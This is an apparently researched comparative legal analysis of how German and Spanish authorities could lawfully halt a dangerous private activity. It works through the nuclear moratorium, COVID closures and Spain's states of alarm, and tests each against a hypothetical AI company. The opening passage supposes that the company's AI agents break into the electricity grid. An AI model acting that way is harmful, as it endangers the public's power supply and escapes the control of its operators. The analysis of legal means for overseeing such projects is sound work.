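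The closest case is version A, in which the company's agents are breaking into the electricity grid. The energy supply is in immediate danger, no market measure will help, and cutting power to the machines that run the agents protects everyone else's supply. This fits the Act's purpose even though electricity is not scarce. But the load distributor's task is to allocate electricity, and dealing with attackers is ordinarily a matter for the police. The government would have a respectable argument but no precedent, and it would have to make its formal finding before it could act.

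### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Kalscheuer and Schönau explain in *Auf Vorrat* (2026) that parliament writes these statutes in advance so that it does not have to legislate in haste and panic. They add that many of the statutes reflect the thinking of an earlier time and need constant updating. The 2004 regulation, for example, provides for ration coupons and official paper forms but contains no specific provisions on computing capacity.

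Two reforms that were still plans in December 2026 would extend the powers to secure supply. *Bund will gesetzliche Vorgaben für Notlagen ausweiten* (dpa-AFX, July 2026) reported that the federal government planned new powers of intervention for 2027 to secure basic supplies for the population and the armed forces in crises, wars and emergencies. *Auf Richtungssuche* (Biskup-Klawon, end of October 2026) reported that a Health Security Act (Gesundheitssicherstellungsgesetz) was also due to join the existing statutes.

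The reform of critical-infrastructure law is further along. In September 2025 the government launched an umbrella act for critical infrastructure (KRITIS-Dachgesetz), and the Bundesrat has since let it through despite reservations about its content, according to the left-wing daily junge Welt. The act is meant to protect essential facilities better and keep them running, so it offers little help to a government that wants to shut one down.

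Gehringer, in *Wenn Zuständigkeiten nicht reichen* (2026), doubts that missing powers are Germany's main problem in civil and military defence. He argues that the existing powers are poorly coordinated, because civil defence, disaster relief and private suppliers each follow their own rules. That is a fair diagnosis for maintaining water and electricity supplies, but powers are missing when the aim is to halt a private project. Even if the supply-security statutes were better coordinated, none of them would allow the state to forbid something merely because it is dangerous.

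## Germany: closing a plant under ordinary safety and police law

German authorities can use ordinary safety and police law to stop an activity on the grounds that it is dangerous. They need neither a Bundestag vote nor a foreign threat, and a local official can sign the order. But they need evidence of the danger. The nuclear moratorium of March 2011, the best-known attempt to halt an industry this way, failed in court partly for lack of such evidence.

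Officials first look for a statute that covers the activity. Reactors fall under the Atomic Energy Act, epidemics under the Infection Protection Act and modified organisms under the Genetic Engineering Act. Such statutes can support more than a ban. For example, the Federal Administrative Court's *Anordnung zur Vernichtung von gentechnisch verändertem Saatgut* (2012) confirmed that authorities can use the Genetic Engineering Act to forbid unlawful acts and to order the removal of their results. Where a special statute fully regulates a danger, officials must meet its conditions and cannot rely instead on the general police clause, which is for dangers that no special statute covers.

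### The general police clause, step by step

Each German state has its own police law, but all contain much the same clause, which lets the authorities take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security or order in an individual case. In 1994 the Bonn authorities used it against Omega, a company that ran an arena where customers shot at each other with laser devices. They banned games of "playing at killing" and threatened a penalty of 10,000 marks for each game. The order survived a challenge that went as far as the European Court of Justice.

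The authority must first establish a concrete danger, which means that in the particular case a protected interest is sufficiently likely to be harmed in the near future if no one intervenes. Protected interests include life, health, property and the working of public institutions. Bonn's reliance on public order and human dignity is unusual, since most closures are about health or property.

"Sufficiently likely" has no fixed threshold. Marburger (1981) explains that danger in police law depends on both the probability of harm and its possible extent, so even a remote possibility of harm can be enough in exceptional cases. A small chance that a dam will burst above a town may justify an order that the same chance of a flooded cellar would not. Officials have to make this forecast from what they know at the time, and if it was reasonable, the order was lawful even if the forecast turns out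 to be wrong.

The forecast must be based on facts, however. In 2012 the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg struck down a ban on carrying glass on the shore of Lake Constance. The city of Konstanz wanted to prevent cuts from broken bottles, but the court found too little evidence that carrying glass there regularly and typically led to serious injury. It held that precautions against merely possible harm were a matter for the legislature. The ban was a general regulation, but an order against a single firm requires at least as high a likelihood of harm.

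Next, the authority must identify the responsible party. This can be whoever causes the danger or whoever owns or controls the thing it comes from, regardless of fault. For example, the authority can order a landlord to remove leaking drums from a rented warehouse even if the landlord did not know about them. It can order someone who is not responsible for the danger to act only if serious harm is imminent and nothing else will work in time, and it usually has to compensate that person.

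The authority then has discretion over whether to act, against whom and by what means. It must actually exercise this discretion, and the measure must be proportionate. Bonn's order against Omega survived partly because it banned only games that simulated killing, so Omega could have kept the arena open for other uses. A firm can offer an equally effective alternative, which the authority should normally accept.

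Before signing a closure order, the authority must usually tell the firm what is planned and let it reply. It may skip this step if an immediate decision appears necessary because delay would be dangerous.

A legal challenge normally suspends an administrative order in Germany, so a firm could sue and keep operating until judgment. To prevent this, the authority must order immediate enforcement and give separate written reasons for it. The firm can then ask a court, in urgent proceedings, to restore the suspension. Urgent measures by police officers on the spot are enforceable immediately without such an order. If the firm still does not comply, the authority can impose penalty payments or use force, for instance by sealing the building.

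### Suspected danger and residual risk

Sometimes officials have grounds for concern but cannot yet tell whether a danger exists. German lawyers call this a suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht). If builders find a metal object that may be a wartime bomb, the authorities can clear the site while experts examine it. The closure has to end once the suspicion is dispelled. Lawyers disagree about how far the general police clause alone supports such interim measures, but the principle that authorities can act on a suspected danger is well established.

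A danger is harder to act on when it is purely theoretical, meaning that no known fact suggests harm but science cannot rule it out. Marburger complained that nuclear lawyers had invented a deplorable variety of terms for this kind of danger. The most useful guidance comes from a dispute over a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border.

In 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed them to license a reactor only if its operator had taken every precaution against damage that the state of science and technology made necessary. A neighbour sued, and the administrative court hearing the case asked whether such an open rule was constitutional for such a hazardous technology. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

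The judges reasoned that parliament has to take the fundamental decision for or against a technology like nuclear power, because it affects citizens' rights so deeply. But parliament does not have to exclude every conceivable harm with absolute certainty. Because human knowledge is limited, a state that insisted on certainty could hardly permit any technology. The law must require the best possible protection against dangers and risks. The uncertainty that remains beyond the threshold of practical reason is residual risk, which everybody has to live with. The judges added that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermine it, and that courts should not substitute their own assessment for the political one.

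Kalkar was about permitting a reactor, not closing one. It establishes that the state need not forbid a residual risk, but leaves parliament free to be stricter. Officials do not have that freedom under the general police clause alone. They can take precautions against a risk that falls short of danger only if a statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, provides for them. Without such a statute, a warning that an AI model might become dangerous, as in version B of the test case, would therefore have to rest on facts about that model.

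### The nuclear moratorium of March 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the government would suspend for three months the longer operating lives that parliament had granted Germany's reactors the previous December, and would review the safety of every plant in the meantime. But a government cannot suspend a statute by announcement, and the suspension would have taken only one reactor, Neckarwestheim 1, off the grid.

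The detailed record comes from *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of an inquiry by the state parliament of Hesse (Hessischer Landtag). On the day of the announcement, the federal environment ministry looked for a legal basis and chose section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This section lets the supervisory authority act against conditions that may create radiation dangers to life, health or property, including by ordering a temporary shutdown. Gerald Hennenhöfer, who headed the ministry's nuclear department, proposed using it against the seven oldest reactors, all of which had started operating by 1980: Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Unterweser and Philippsburg 1. Some accounts, including World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, count eight by including Krümmel, a newer reactor that was already idle.

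Nobody in the federal government seriously considered a new statute. Ronald Pofalla, who ran the Chancellery, told the inquiry that legislation would have taken at least a few weeks, whereas an administrative order could take effect immediately.

The states supervise nuclear plants on the Federation's behalf, so their ministries had to sign the orders. On 16 March the federal ministry sent them a letter with the legal basis and reasons to use. It said that a suspected danger existed as soon as justified uncertainty meant that harm could not be completely ruled out. The letter did not name a defect in any of the seven reactors, and it said that the safety of German plants had been undisputed until then.

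Hennenhöfer defended this approach before the inquiry. He argued that nobody yet knew what had happened in Japan and that German engineers might have been calculating earthquake risks wrongly. In his view, the states should have admitted that they were shutting the reactors down because they did not know enough, rather than justifying the shutdown with speculation. This was a fair argument for reviewing the reactors but a weaker one for switching them off during the review, particularly in Hesse, where the state's own nuclear supervisors had concluded on 14 March that nothing learned from Fukushima required a shutdown at Biblis. The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute, objected that nobody had assessed the suspected danger at any of the seven plants and that the orders were therefore probably unlawful.

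Hesse's officials saw the problem before the order went out. Guntram Finke, the head of the nuclear department, testified that he had told the minister that his staff could not support the order as drafted. By his account the minister then relieved them of responsibility for its content and kept them on as a "qualified typing office". On 17 March a lawyer in the state's justice ministry warned that:

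- the draft did not explain what new knowledge from Japan made Biblis dangerous, although parliament had just accepted the continued operation of these plants;
- the political statements by the federal and state governments had no legal weight and might distract from the real grounds;
- RWE, the operator, would not have had a proper hearing merely because it knew of the plan from the media;
- the draft did not order immediate enforcement, so a lawsuit would suspend it.

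Finke testified that he and the minister's office manager agreed that he would throw the memo away. She did not remember this and had kept her copy. The ministry corrected a section on legal remedies, which the lawyer had also criticised, but left the main points unchanged.

On 18 March Hesse ordered RWE to shut down Biblis A for three months and forbade it to restart Biblis B, which was offline for maintenance. Hesse held no formal hearing. Its officials thought RWE already knew the grounds and the date, and RWE had said publicly that it would comply. They also argued that a serious hearing would take weeks and change nothing, because the federal government had already decided. None of the other states held a hearing either. Baden-Württemberg had issued its orders within hours of receiving the letter.

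RWE sued on 1 April. Because Hesse had not ordered immediate enforcement, the company could then lawfully have restarted Biblis A, but it did not. It did not restart the reactor after the three months either (Wieland 2014, *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*). When the orders expired in June, RWE instead asked the court to declare that they had been unlawful, so that it could claim damages.

The higher administrative court of Hesse, in Kassel, ruled the shutdown order unlawful on 27 February 2013, on two grounds that were each sufficient. First, the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing. Second, the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal because the lack of a proper hearing was enough to decide the case. Only the Kassel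 court therefore ruled on danger and discretion, but its findings are still the closest precedent for a German stop order based on a general fear about a technology.

The reactors' permanent closure did not depend on the orders, because Parliament ended their operating licences by statute from 6 August 2011. In *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court objected mainly to how that statute treated some of the operators' unused electricity quotas and investments.

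### The COVID-19 closures

In the spring of 2020 the German states closed shops, restaurants and theatres under section 28 of the Infection Protection Act, which allows "necessary protective measures" against a communicable disease and is almost as broadly worded as the general police clause. As the closures continued, courts and scholars increasingly doubted whether such a vague provision was a sufficient legal basis. In November 2020 parliament added a list of permitted measures, including closing shops and restaurants.

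In April 2021 parliament went further and imposed restrictions itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’*, this "federal emergency brake" applied in any district where new infections over seven days exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents. The restrictions included limits on private contacts, a curfew from 10 p.m. and the closure of many businesses, and they took effect without any official having to sign an order or decide whether a particular restaurant was dangerous.

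The Federal Constitutional Court first refused to suspend the curfew, but it stressed in its press release, *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021), that this did not mean the curfew was constitutional. In its main rulings in November 2021, the court upheld the curfews and contact limits and, in a parallel case, school closures. DW's *Federal COVID measures were legal* (2021) covers both decisions.

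According to the headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), measures against a pandemic must meet the usual constitutional standards in every respect. Parliament's latitude came from how the court treated uncertain facts. Where rights are seriously restricted, doubts about the facts must not simply count against the people affected. But if science cannot yet provide a clear picture, it is enough that parliament assessed the available information in a proper and tenable way. The court therefore examined whether parliament's forecast was defensible, not whether it was right. It also took into account that the restrictions were temporary and applied only where infections were high.

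The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties group that supported some of the complaints, objected that almost anything can seem justifiable during a pandemic if the court looks only for a defensible view. That is a real weakness of the test, but the court checked the evidence carefully. Parliament also had far more evidence, including a year of infection and hospital figures, than the environment ministry had about Biblis.

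The 2021 emergency brake rulings did not decide whether the state could close businesses. One complaint also challenged the restrictions on shops, restaurants, sport, leisure and cultural venues, but the court found that part inadmissible, according to the press release reproduced by LabourNet (2021). The Federal Administrative Court did approve some closures in November 2022, when it upheld Saxony's closure of restaurants and sports facilities in spring 2020 and accepted section 28 as a sufficient basis for that early phase.

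The court's deference may not extend to the closure of a single plant. The court deferred to parliament, which was legislating for the whole country against a disease that was already killing people. The Kassel court did not show the same deference to a ministry that had closed two reactors because of an accident on another continent. If the evidence is thin, a statute is safer than an order, and it can be passed quickly. The emergency brake took about ten days to go from the cabinet to the statute book. However, a statute aimed at a single firm would raise other problems.

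### A checklist before signing

1. **Competent authority.** Find out who decides and who signs, and get any instruction in writing. The Hessian inquiry's majority concluded that the federal ministry had taken over the decision on Biblis. The Bundesregierung, the federal government, denied this. Opposition parties in Hesse filed dissenting reports. The federal ministry never issued a formal instruction, which would have left less room for the argument.
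2. **Evidence.** Record facts about the particular site. If there is only a suspicion, write down what is unknown, which examination will clear it up and why the plant cannot run in the meantime. The last point is the one most easily forgotten, since the newer German reactors kept running during the same safety review.
3. **Hearing.** Hold one, even if it is short. A working group in the federal environment ministry had wanted to give the reactor operators until noon on the Friday to reply, and its head thought officials could deal with the answers within hours. An authority that has skipped the hearing can still make up for it later, which Hesse never did.
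4. **Reasons.** Explain why this firm, why now and why a milder measure would not be enough. A text supplied by another ministry is a poor substitute, because it makes it look as though the signing authority never used its own discretion. Immediate enforcement needs its own paragraph.
5. **Term.** Tie the end date to the danger or the examination, and lift the order early if the reason for it disappears. Under the emergency brake, restrictions ended in a district once infections had stayed below the threshold for five working days, and the whole scheme expired on 30 June 2021. The moratorium had a clear limit too, but three months was still too long for an order that should not have been made.

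## Spain: choosing between the states of alarm, exception and siege

The Spanish government can declare a state of alarm without a parliamentary vote, so it can have emergency powers over a company within hours. Those powers allow it to take the company over, but only the rules for a state of exception expressly allow it to suspend the company's operations.

### Triggers, votes and time limits

Article 116 of the Constitution sets the procedure for each state. The implementing statute, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio* (1981) ("the Organic Law"), adds the triggers and the powers. The official English translation, BOE's *The Spanish Constitution* (1978), calls the state of exception a "state of emergency".

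| State | What must be true | Who declares it | Time limit | Powers over businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A catastrophe or major accident, a health crisis, a shortage of basic goods, or a stoppage of essential public services combined with one of these | Government, by decree; Congress authorises any extension by ordinary majority | 15 days; no fixed limit on an extension | Occupy premises, requisition goods, ration services and basic goods |
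| Exception | Such grave disruption of rights, institutions, essential services or public order that ordinary powers cannot restore order | Government, by decree, after Congress has authorised it by ordinary majority | 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 | Take over businesses that may cause or feed disorder, and suspend their activities |
| Siege | An actual or threatened insurrection or act of force against Spain's sovereignty, territory or constitutional order, which nothing else can resolve | Congress, by absolute majority (176 of 350 members), on the government's proposal | Set by Congress | All of the above, carried out by a military authority |

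The Council of Ministers decides on a state of alarm, the King signs the decree and a minister countersigns it. The decree takes effect as soon as the official gazette publishes it. If the emergency is confined to one region, the regional president can ask the government to declare a state of alarm, and the government can delegate its emergency powers to the regional president.

A state of siege can be declared when there is only a threat of insurrection, but a state of alarm requires a serious disruption that has already occurred, and a state of exception requires public order to be gravely disturbed already. A warning about what an AI model may do after training, as in version B of the test case, therefore fits neither alarm nor exception well. A new kind of accident fits the state of alarm more easily, because the Organic Law lists earthquakes, floods, fires and large accidents only as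 examples of a catastrophe.

To obtain a state of exception, the government must tell Congress which rights it wants to suspend, what measures it will take, where and for how long, and the highest fine it may impose. Congress can amend the request. The government must return to Congress for any measure outside the decree, so if it expects to close a company, it should include that in the first request. The state of alarm has no special scale of fines, so a company that ignores an order faces whatever penalties ordinary statutes provide.

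In all three states, the authorities may do only what is strictly indispensable to restore normality. Their measures lapse when the state ends, except for penalties that have become final. An order to stop a project under a state of alarm therefore ends when the state of alarm does, even if the project is still just as dangerous. The company can challenge the order in court while it is in force, and may have a claim to compensation.

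### Occupying a site or suspending its activities

Article 11(c) of the Organic Law contains the main power over businesses under a state of alarm. The government may intervene in and temporarily occupy industries, factories, workshops or premises of any kind except private homes, and must inform the ministries concerned. The business need not have any connection to the emergency. After an earthquake, for example, the government could occupy a warehouse for its floor space.

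Article 26, which applies under a state of exception, is narrower because it covers only industries and shops that may cause or contribute to a disturbance of public order, such as a workshop making petrol bombs for rioters. But it explicitly allows the government to order their takeover "and the temporary suspension" of their activities. The government can also provisionally close bars, entertainment venues and similar places.

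The best argument that Article 11(c) lets the government halt a business instead of running it comes from a comparison with Article 12(2). Article 12(2) lets the government take over companies "in order to ensure their functioning" when essential services have stopped or basic goods are short. Article 11(c) does not state this purpose, which suggests that the state may also occupy a plant and leave it idle. It would be odd if officials could occupy a chemical works that was leaking gas into a town but had to keep it running.

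The argument against using a state of alarm starts from Article 26, which expressly authorises the suspension of a business under a state of exception. That state needs Congress's prior consent. A company could reasonably object that the government was using the easier procedure, the state of alarm, to obtain a power that Parliament had attached to the state of exception.

The government's argument seems stronger if officials enter the site and take control of it than if they only send a letter telling the company to stop, because a letter leaves the company in possession and nothing has been occupied. A government relying on Article 11(c) should therefore order an occupation, explain why control of the site is indispensable, and make the halt part of the occupation. Occupying a data centre would also let officials see whether the machines are still running.

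The exception for private homes may matter to a company, because Spanish courts extend the inviolability of the home, to a degree, to premises from which a company is managed and where it keeps its confidential papers. The head office is more likely to have that protection than a hall of rented servers, so officials should take more care there and may need a judge's warrant to enter.

Article 11(b) also allows the state to temporarily requisition goods of every kind. This would cover servers and probably the disks that store model files, though the state would have to return them. Under a state of exception, if Congress agreed to suspend the secrecy of communications, the government could also intercept communications to investigate apparent crimes or maintain public order. That might help it discover that someone was sending the files abroad.

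Under Article 28, the government can use alarm powers as well as exception powers during a state of exception if the public-order crisis has produced, or coincides with, one of the circumstances that justify a state of alarm. A state of siege makes both sets of powers available. For a company, the difference is that the officers at its site then answer to a military authority, which the government appoints and directs.

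Article 55.1 of the Constitution does not allow freedom of enterprise to be suspended in any of the three states. The structure of the Organic Law is consistent with this. Its articles on house searches, intercepted messages, demonstrations and strikes apply only if Congress has agreed to suspend the right in question, whereas Article 26, which covers the suspension of a company's activities, has no such condition. Because the company keeps its right to freedom of enterprise, the closure must still be proportionate. Moving from alarm to exception therefore gives the government a clearer legal text but does not weaken the company's legal position.

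### Air traffic control in December 2010

Spain first used Article 116 to make air traffic controllers return to work. On 3 December 2010 civilian controllers left their posts and the authorities closed Spanish airspace. That day the government put air traffic control under the air force by decree and ordered the air force's chief of staff to require the absent controllers to return (BOE, 2010). This did not end the crisis, so the cabinet declared a state of alarm on 4 December.

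The declaration, BOE's *Real Decreto 1673/2010, de 4 de diciembre* (2010), covered only the control towers and centres of the public airport operator, AENA, and the controllers who worked there. While it was in force, the controllers counted as military personnel and were subject to military orders and military criminal law. The gazette published it at 12.30. By 13.30, according to EFE's *Gobierno declara estado de alarma para resolver espera de 600.000 afectados* (2010), 28 of the 58 control centres were working.

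A stoppage of essential services justifies a state of alarm only in combination with another listed circumstance. The government therefore described the closed airspace as a public calamity and also cited shortages, although the trigger was a labour dispute. Teruel Lozano reports that the Constitutional Court later treated this episode as a departure from the idea that a state of alarm is only for natural and technological disasters.

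The extension stretched the wording of the law further. On 16 December Congress allowed the state of alarm to continue until midnight on 15 January 2011. The decree that followed, BOE's *Real Decreto 1717/2010, de 17 de diciembre* (2010), acknowledged that the controllers had returned to work and the service was running normally under military direction. It justified the extension on the grounds that the system still needed stabilising and the public feared a repeat. A government could cite this as a precedent for keeping control of a site after the immediate danger has passed, though the original disruption in this case was real and enormous.

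The precedent also confirms that a state of alarm can be confined to one employer's facilities. But the order required a service to resume, the situation Article 12(2) was written for, so nobody had to decide whether Article 11(c) also allows the government to shut something down.

### The business closures of March 2020

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, ordinary health law already let authorities take "necessary measures" against a transmissible disease. Garrido López (2026) explains in *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* that this was not a sufficient basis for confining the whole population. The leaders of the three main parties on the right asked for a state of alarm, and nobody asked for a state of exception. The pandemic was not a crisis of public order, and the repressive powers available under a state of exception would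 have done little against a virus.

BOE's *Real Decreto 463/2020, de 14 de marzo* (2020) declared the state of alarm for all of Spain on the grounds of a health crisis and shortages. Article 10 closed most shops to the public, with exceptions such as food shops, pharmacies and petrol stations. It also closed museums, theatres, sports venues and the other places listed in an annex, and limited restaurants to home delivery.

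These closures applied to whole categories of business and took effect without a separate order to each one. The authorities also had to suspend the activity of any establishment that they judged might create a risk of contagion because of the way it was operating. They could therefore close a single business based on an official's assessment, which is closer to what a government would need against one project than the general list is.

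The decree also empowered the ministers of health, the interior, defence and transport to issue orders, each within their own field, with the health minister covering whatever was left. They could do so without any administrative procedure, so they did not have to hear a company first, whereas Hesse should have heard RWE. Police officers could inspect premises and stop prohibited activities on the spot. The health minister could also occupy factories and premises, a power copied almost word for word from Article 11(c).

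Under Article 10(6) the health minister could change, extend or restrict the closures, a power that the Constitutional Court later cut back. On 19 March the minister used this power to close tourist accommodation, in an order included in BOE's *Crisis Sanitaria COVID-19* (2020). Four days later the transport ministry declared some of that accommodation an essential service.

Article 11 does not list closing shops among its measures, and Garrido López concedes that the restrictions of March 2020 went beyond the wording of the Organic Law. Article 12(1) is a better basis for the business closures. In a catastrophe or health crisis, it adds the measures available under the rules on infectious diseases, the environment, water and forest fires. Spanish health law allows authorities to close businesses, so the government could do the same under the state of alarm. This health-law route is of little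 use for stopping a dangerous computation unless the computation threatens health.

Congress authorised the first extension on 25 March with 321 votes. The second received 270 votes and the third 269, and the state of alarm ended on 21 June. All 52 members of the far-right party Vox voted for the first extension, but on 28 April the party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the restrictions, including the closures, which it said had suspended freedom of enterprise. The court rejected that part of the challenge.

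### Why the halt to non-essential work came through a decree-law

The closures of 14 March left factories, building sites and offices open. Two weeks later the government stopped non-essential work as well, using a decree-law, BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 10/2020, de 29 de marzo* (2020), rather than amending the list of closed businesses. The constitution allows decree-laws in cases of extraordinary and urgent need. The government can issue one without declaring an emergency, and Congress must then approve or reject it within thirty days.

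The decree-law put employees in non-essential activities on compulsory paid leave from 30 March to 9 April, but did not order any company to close. Employees kept their full pay and had to make up the lost hours after the state of alarm ended and by 31 December. Companies could keep the skeleton staff they would have on a weekend or public holiday, and could use 30 March to shut down processes that they could not stop immediately. *Real Decreto-ley 10/2020, de 29 de marzo*, a note from Aparejadores Madrid, the city's professional body of building engineers, observed that in practice the measure paralysed every non-essential sector.

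The government chose a labour measure because it wanted to keep people off trains and buses, and most of the remaining journeys were trips to work. It did not regard the factories themselves as the danger. According to a draft circulated as the Consejo de Ministros' *Real Decreto Ley 10/2020, de 29 de marzo de 2020* (2020), only a compulsory measure would work because the existing labour-law tools depended on the employer's will.

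The government also had to settle who would pay. A closure order would have stopped the work but left open whether wages continued and whether staff had to make up the hours later. Both are matters of employment law, which a decree-law can change. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Permiso retribuido obligatorio y recuperable para empresas con servicios no esenciales* (2020), a law firm's note, stressed how far the scheme departed from ordinary rules on leave. The government's press release, La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2020), presented it as a way to protect jobs and let business resume afterwards. Public cost may also have mattered, since employers kept paying wages in return for hours they would recover, whereas outright closures would probably have sent many more workers into publicly funded furlough schemes.

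The government's remaining argument was that even the urgent parliamentary procedure would take too long. Congress had approved the decree-law by 9 April, the last day of the stoppage. Parliament later replaced it with an ordinary statute, Law 4/2021, whose preamble (BOE, 2021) repeats the explanation about journeys to work.

The scheme would be almost useless as a model for stopping an AI company. It put workers on leave but did not require computers to be shut down, and it exempted essential IT services and anyone who could work remotely. A training run could have continued through all eleven days with one technician on a weekend shift.

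Spain's government, like Italy's, can create a statutory basis within a day by issuing a decree-law, and could in principle use one to forbid a dangerous kind of computation. Article 86 of the Constitution says that decree-laws may not "affect" the rights in its first part, which include freedom of enterprise. Because almost any economic measure touches some right, the Constitutional Court has long read this as barring only decree-laws that regulate a right in general or attack its essential content. A narrow, temporary halt might pass that test, but a general licensing system for AI development would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

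### Options below the state of alarm

Spain passed two statutes in 2015 for crises that do not require Article 116. The National Security Law (Ley 36/2015) applies to companies as well as public authorities, and leaves the states of alarm and exception to their own rules (BOE, 2015). It lets the prime minister declare a "situation of interest for national security" by royal decree, and then coordinate ministries and regions more closely. Those bodies still have only their ordinary powers, so the declaration gives nobody a new power to close a business. In March 2020 the government activated the law's crisis committee for support, but took its powers over businesses from the state of alarm.

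Article 7 bis of the civil-protection law (Ley 17/2015) is worded more clearly for a stop order than anything in Article 11 of the Organic Law, and it requires neither a decree of alarm nor a vote. If the nature of the emergency makes it necessary, the civil-protection authorities can requisition goods, temporarily take over what they need and, where appropriate, suspend activities. The law defines an emergency as a collective risk, arising from some event, that puts people or property in imminent danger.

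A company would reply that Article 7 bis concerns the public's duty to assist with relief work. On that reading, officials could stop a quarry from blasting while rescuers searched nearby, but could not close it on the ground that the blasting itself was dangerous. The wording contains no such limit, and a risk that comes from the activity itself seems an even better reason to suspend it. Still, closing the quarry on that ground would be a bold use of a law that officials mostly associate with fires and floods.

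Regional governments usually direct civil protection. The interior minister can take over by declaring an emergency of national interest, either on the minister's own initiative or at the request of a regional government or the central government's delegate in that region.

On 29 October 2024 floods killed more than 220 people, nearly all of them in the province of Valencia. The regional government stayed in command of the response. The national government sent soldiers and police but declared neither a state of alarm nor an emergency of national interest, although it could have done either without a request from the region. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez argued for reinforcing the regional administration rather than replacing it, while the leader of the opposition called on him to take over. On 5 November the cabinet used the civil-protection law to declare the flooded areas a disaster zone,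 which made them eligible for aid.

All of mainland Spain lost electricity at 12.33 on 28 April 2025. This time several regional presidents asked the state to take charge, and the interior ministry declared an emergency of national interest in eight regions. The others kept command of their own response. The government again did not declare a state of alarm, even though a national blackout could plausibly count as a catastrophe that had stopped essential services. Most of the supply was back by the next morning.

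The government did not have to halt a company in either case, so Article 7 bis was not tested as a power to close one. But the choices matter for anyone who wants to use Article 116, because every state of emergency requires ordinary powers to be insufficient. If civil-protection authorities could lawfully suspend a project the same day, its owner would ask why the government had needed a state of alarm. The government would need a concrete reason, such as an emergency spanning regions whose authorities refused to act together, or a need to requisition equipment far from the site.

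## Spain: what the Constitutional Court has required since 2021

A state of alarm allows the government to limit rights but not to suspend them. In 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court distinguished the two by how severe a measure was. Since November 2024, it has asked whether the authorities formally suspended the right. The newer test makes a state of alarm a legally safer basis for a severe stop order, but the change helps less than it might seem to, because the court never used the older test to protect businesses from closure.

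### Why home confinement counted as a suspension

The decree of 14 March 2020 allowed people onto the streets only for certain purposes, such as buying food, going to work or caring for a relative, and they normally had to go alone. In judgment 148/2021 of 14 July 2021, the Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) ruled by six votes to five that these restrictions had suspended freedom of movement. The more than fifty Vox deputies who brought the challenge did not dispute that the government could declare a state of alarm, so the court examined only the individual measures.

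The majority held that a measure taken under a state of alarm must meet three conditions, considered in order. The Organic Law must provide for it, it must not be so severe that it amounts to a suspension of the right, and it must be proportionate. The majority found that confinement failed the second condition because it amounted to a suspension.

The majority saw suspension as an extreme form of limitation. People can normally use the streets without giving a reason, but the decree required everybody to stay off them, everywhere and at all hours, unless an exception applied. The majority thought this went much further than the limits on movement at particular times and places that the Organic Law allows during a state of alarm. In its view, the decree had removed freedom of movement altogether, and with it the freedom to move house.

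The majority was concerned that if a measure counted as a limitation whenever the government called it one, the government could impose very severe restrictions without the prior vote in Congress that a state of exception requires. The majority thought the pandemic would have justified a state of exception, even though a virus is not a public-order crisis in the usual sense. It reasoned that once a disaster becomes severe enough, its effects matter more than its cause.

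According to Presno Linera and García Majado, constitutional lawyers at the University of Oviedo, all five dissenting judges considered the confinement a lawful limitation of freedom of movement. Cándido Conde-Pumpido complained that the majority had disarmed the state against pandemics by taking away the legal instrument for health crises. Juan Antonio Xiol Ríos argued that a right is suspended only when the constitutional provision protecting it temporarily loses its effect, and that freedom of movement had stayed in force throughout. He also predicted that the court would one day revise its judgment.

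Scholars were similarly divided. Manuel Aragón Reyes, among others, defended the judgment. Garrido López, one of its critics, points out that courts in France, Italy, Germany and several other European countries reviewed comparable restrictions and that none found a suspension of rights.

### Why the business closures survived

On the majority's reasoning, the business closures look like suspensions too, since a closed cinema could not show films to the public at any hour or for any purpose. But the court upheld the closures as a "very intense limitation" because they had a basis in the Organic Law, were proportionate and were not general. They applied to certain sectors, with many exceptions, and left the rest of the economy open.

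Garrido López finds this unconvincing. The closures affected tens of thousands of businesses, and the court did not explain what "general" meant or how many exceptions would stop a measure from being general. He cites Gabriel Doménech Pascual, who suspected the court of avoiding the result of its own definition. No emergency state allows the government to suspend freedom of enterprise, so if closing a restaurant had counted as a suspension, nothing could have justified it.

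The suspicion is plausible and suggests that the court would have been reluctant to use the severity test against any business closure. The court's point about generality also helps a government that wants to stop one project, because such an order leaves everyone else free to trade. The company could reply that the right belongs to it individually and that its own closure is total. Judgment 148/2021 contains no good answer to that, but a court could still consider the order's severity when deciding whether it was proportionate.

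### What a minister may add to the decree

Vox won one point on the closures. According to Covid-19 Litigation's *Spain, Constitutional Court, 14 July 2021, Sentencia 148/2021*, a case note in a University of Trento database, the court struck out the words "modify" and "extend" from Article 10(6), which the government had added to the decree on 17 March 2020. The health minister could then narrow the closures but not widen them.

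The defect was the lack of congressional oversight, not the severity of the closures. The government has to account to Congress for a decree declaring a state of alarm, and Congress votes on any extension. Neither check applies to a ministerial order. A minister who ordered more businesses to close, as happened with tourist accommodation on 19 March 2020, was therefore limiting freedom of enterprise further than the decree did, without that oversight.

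The cabinet must therefore decide what a stop order covers and put that in the decree. A decree that halted one named data centre and let a minister add others would have the same defect as Article 10(6). If the company moved its work to a second site, the cabinet could issue another decree and account to Congress for that one as well. The Organic Law allows further decrees while the state of alarm lasts.

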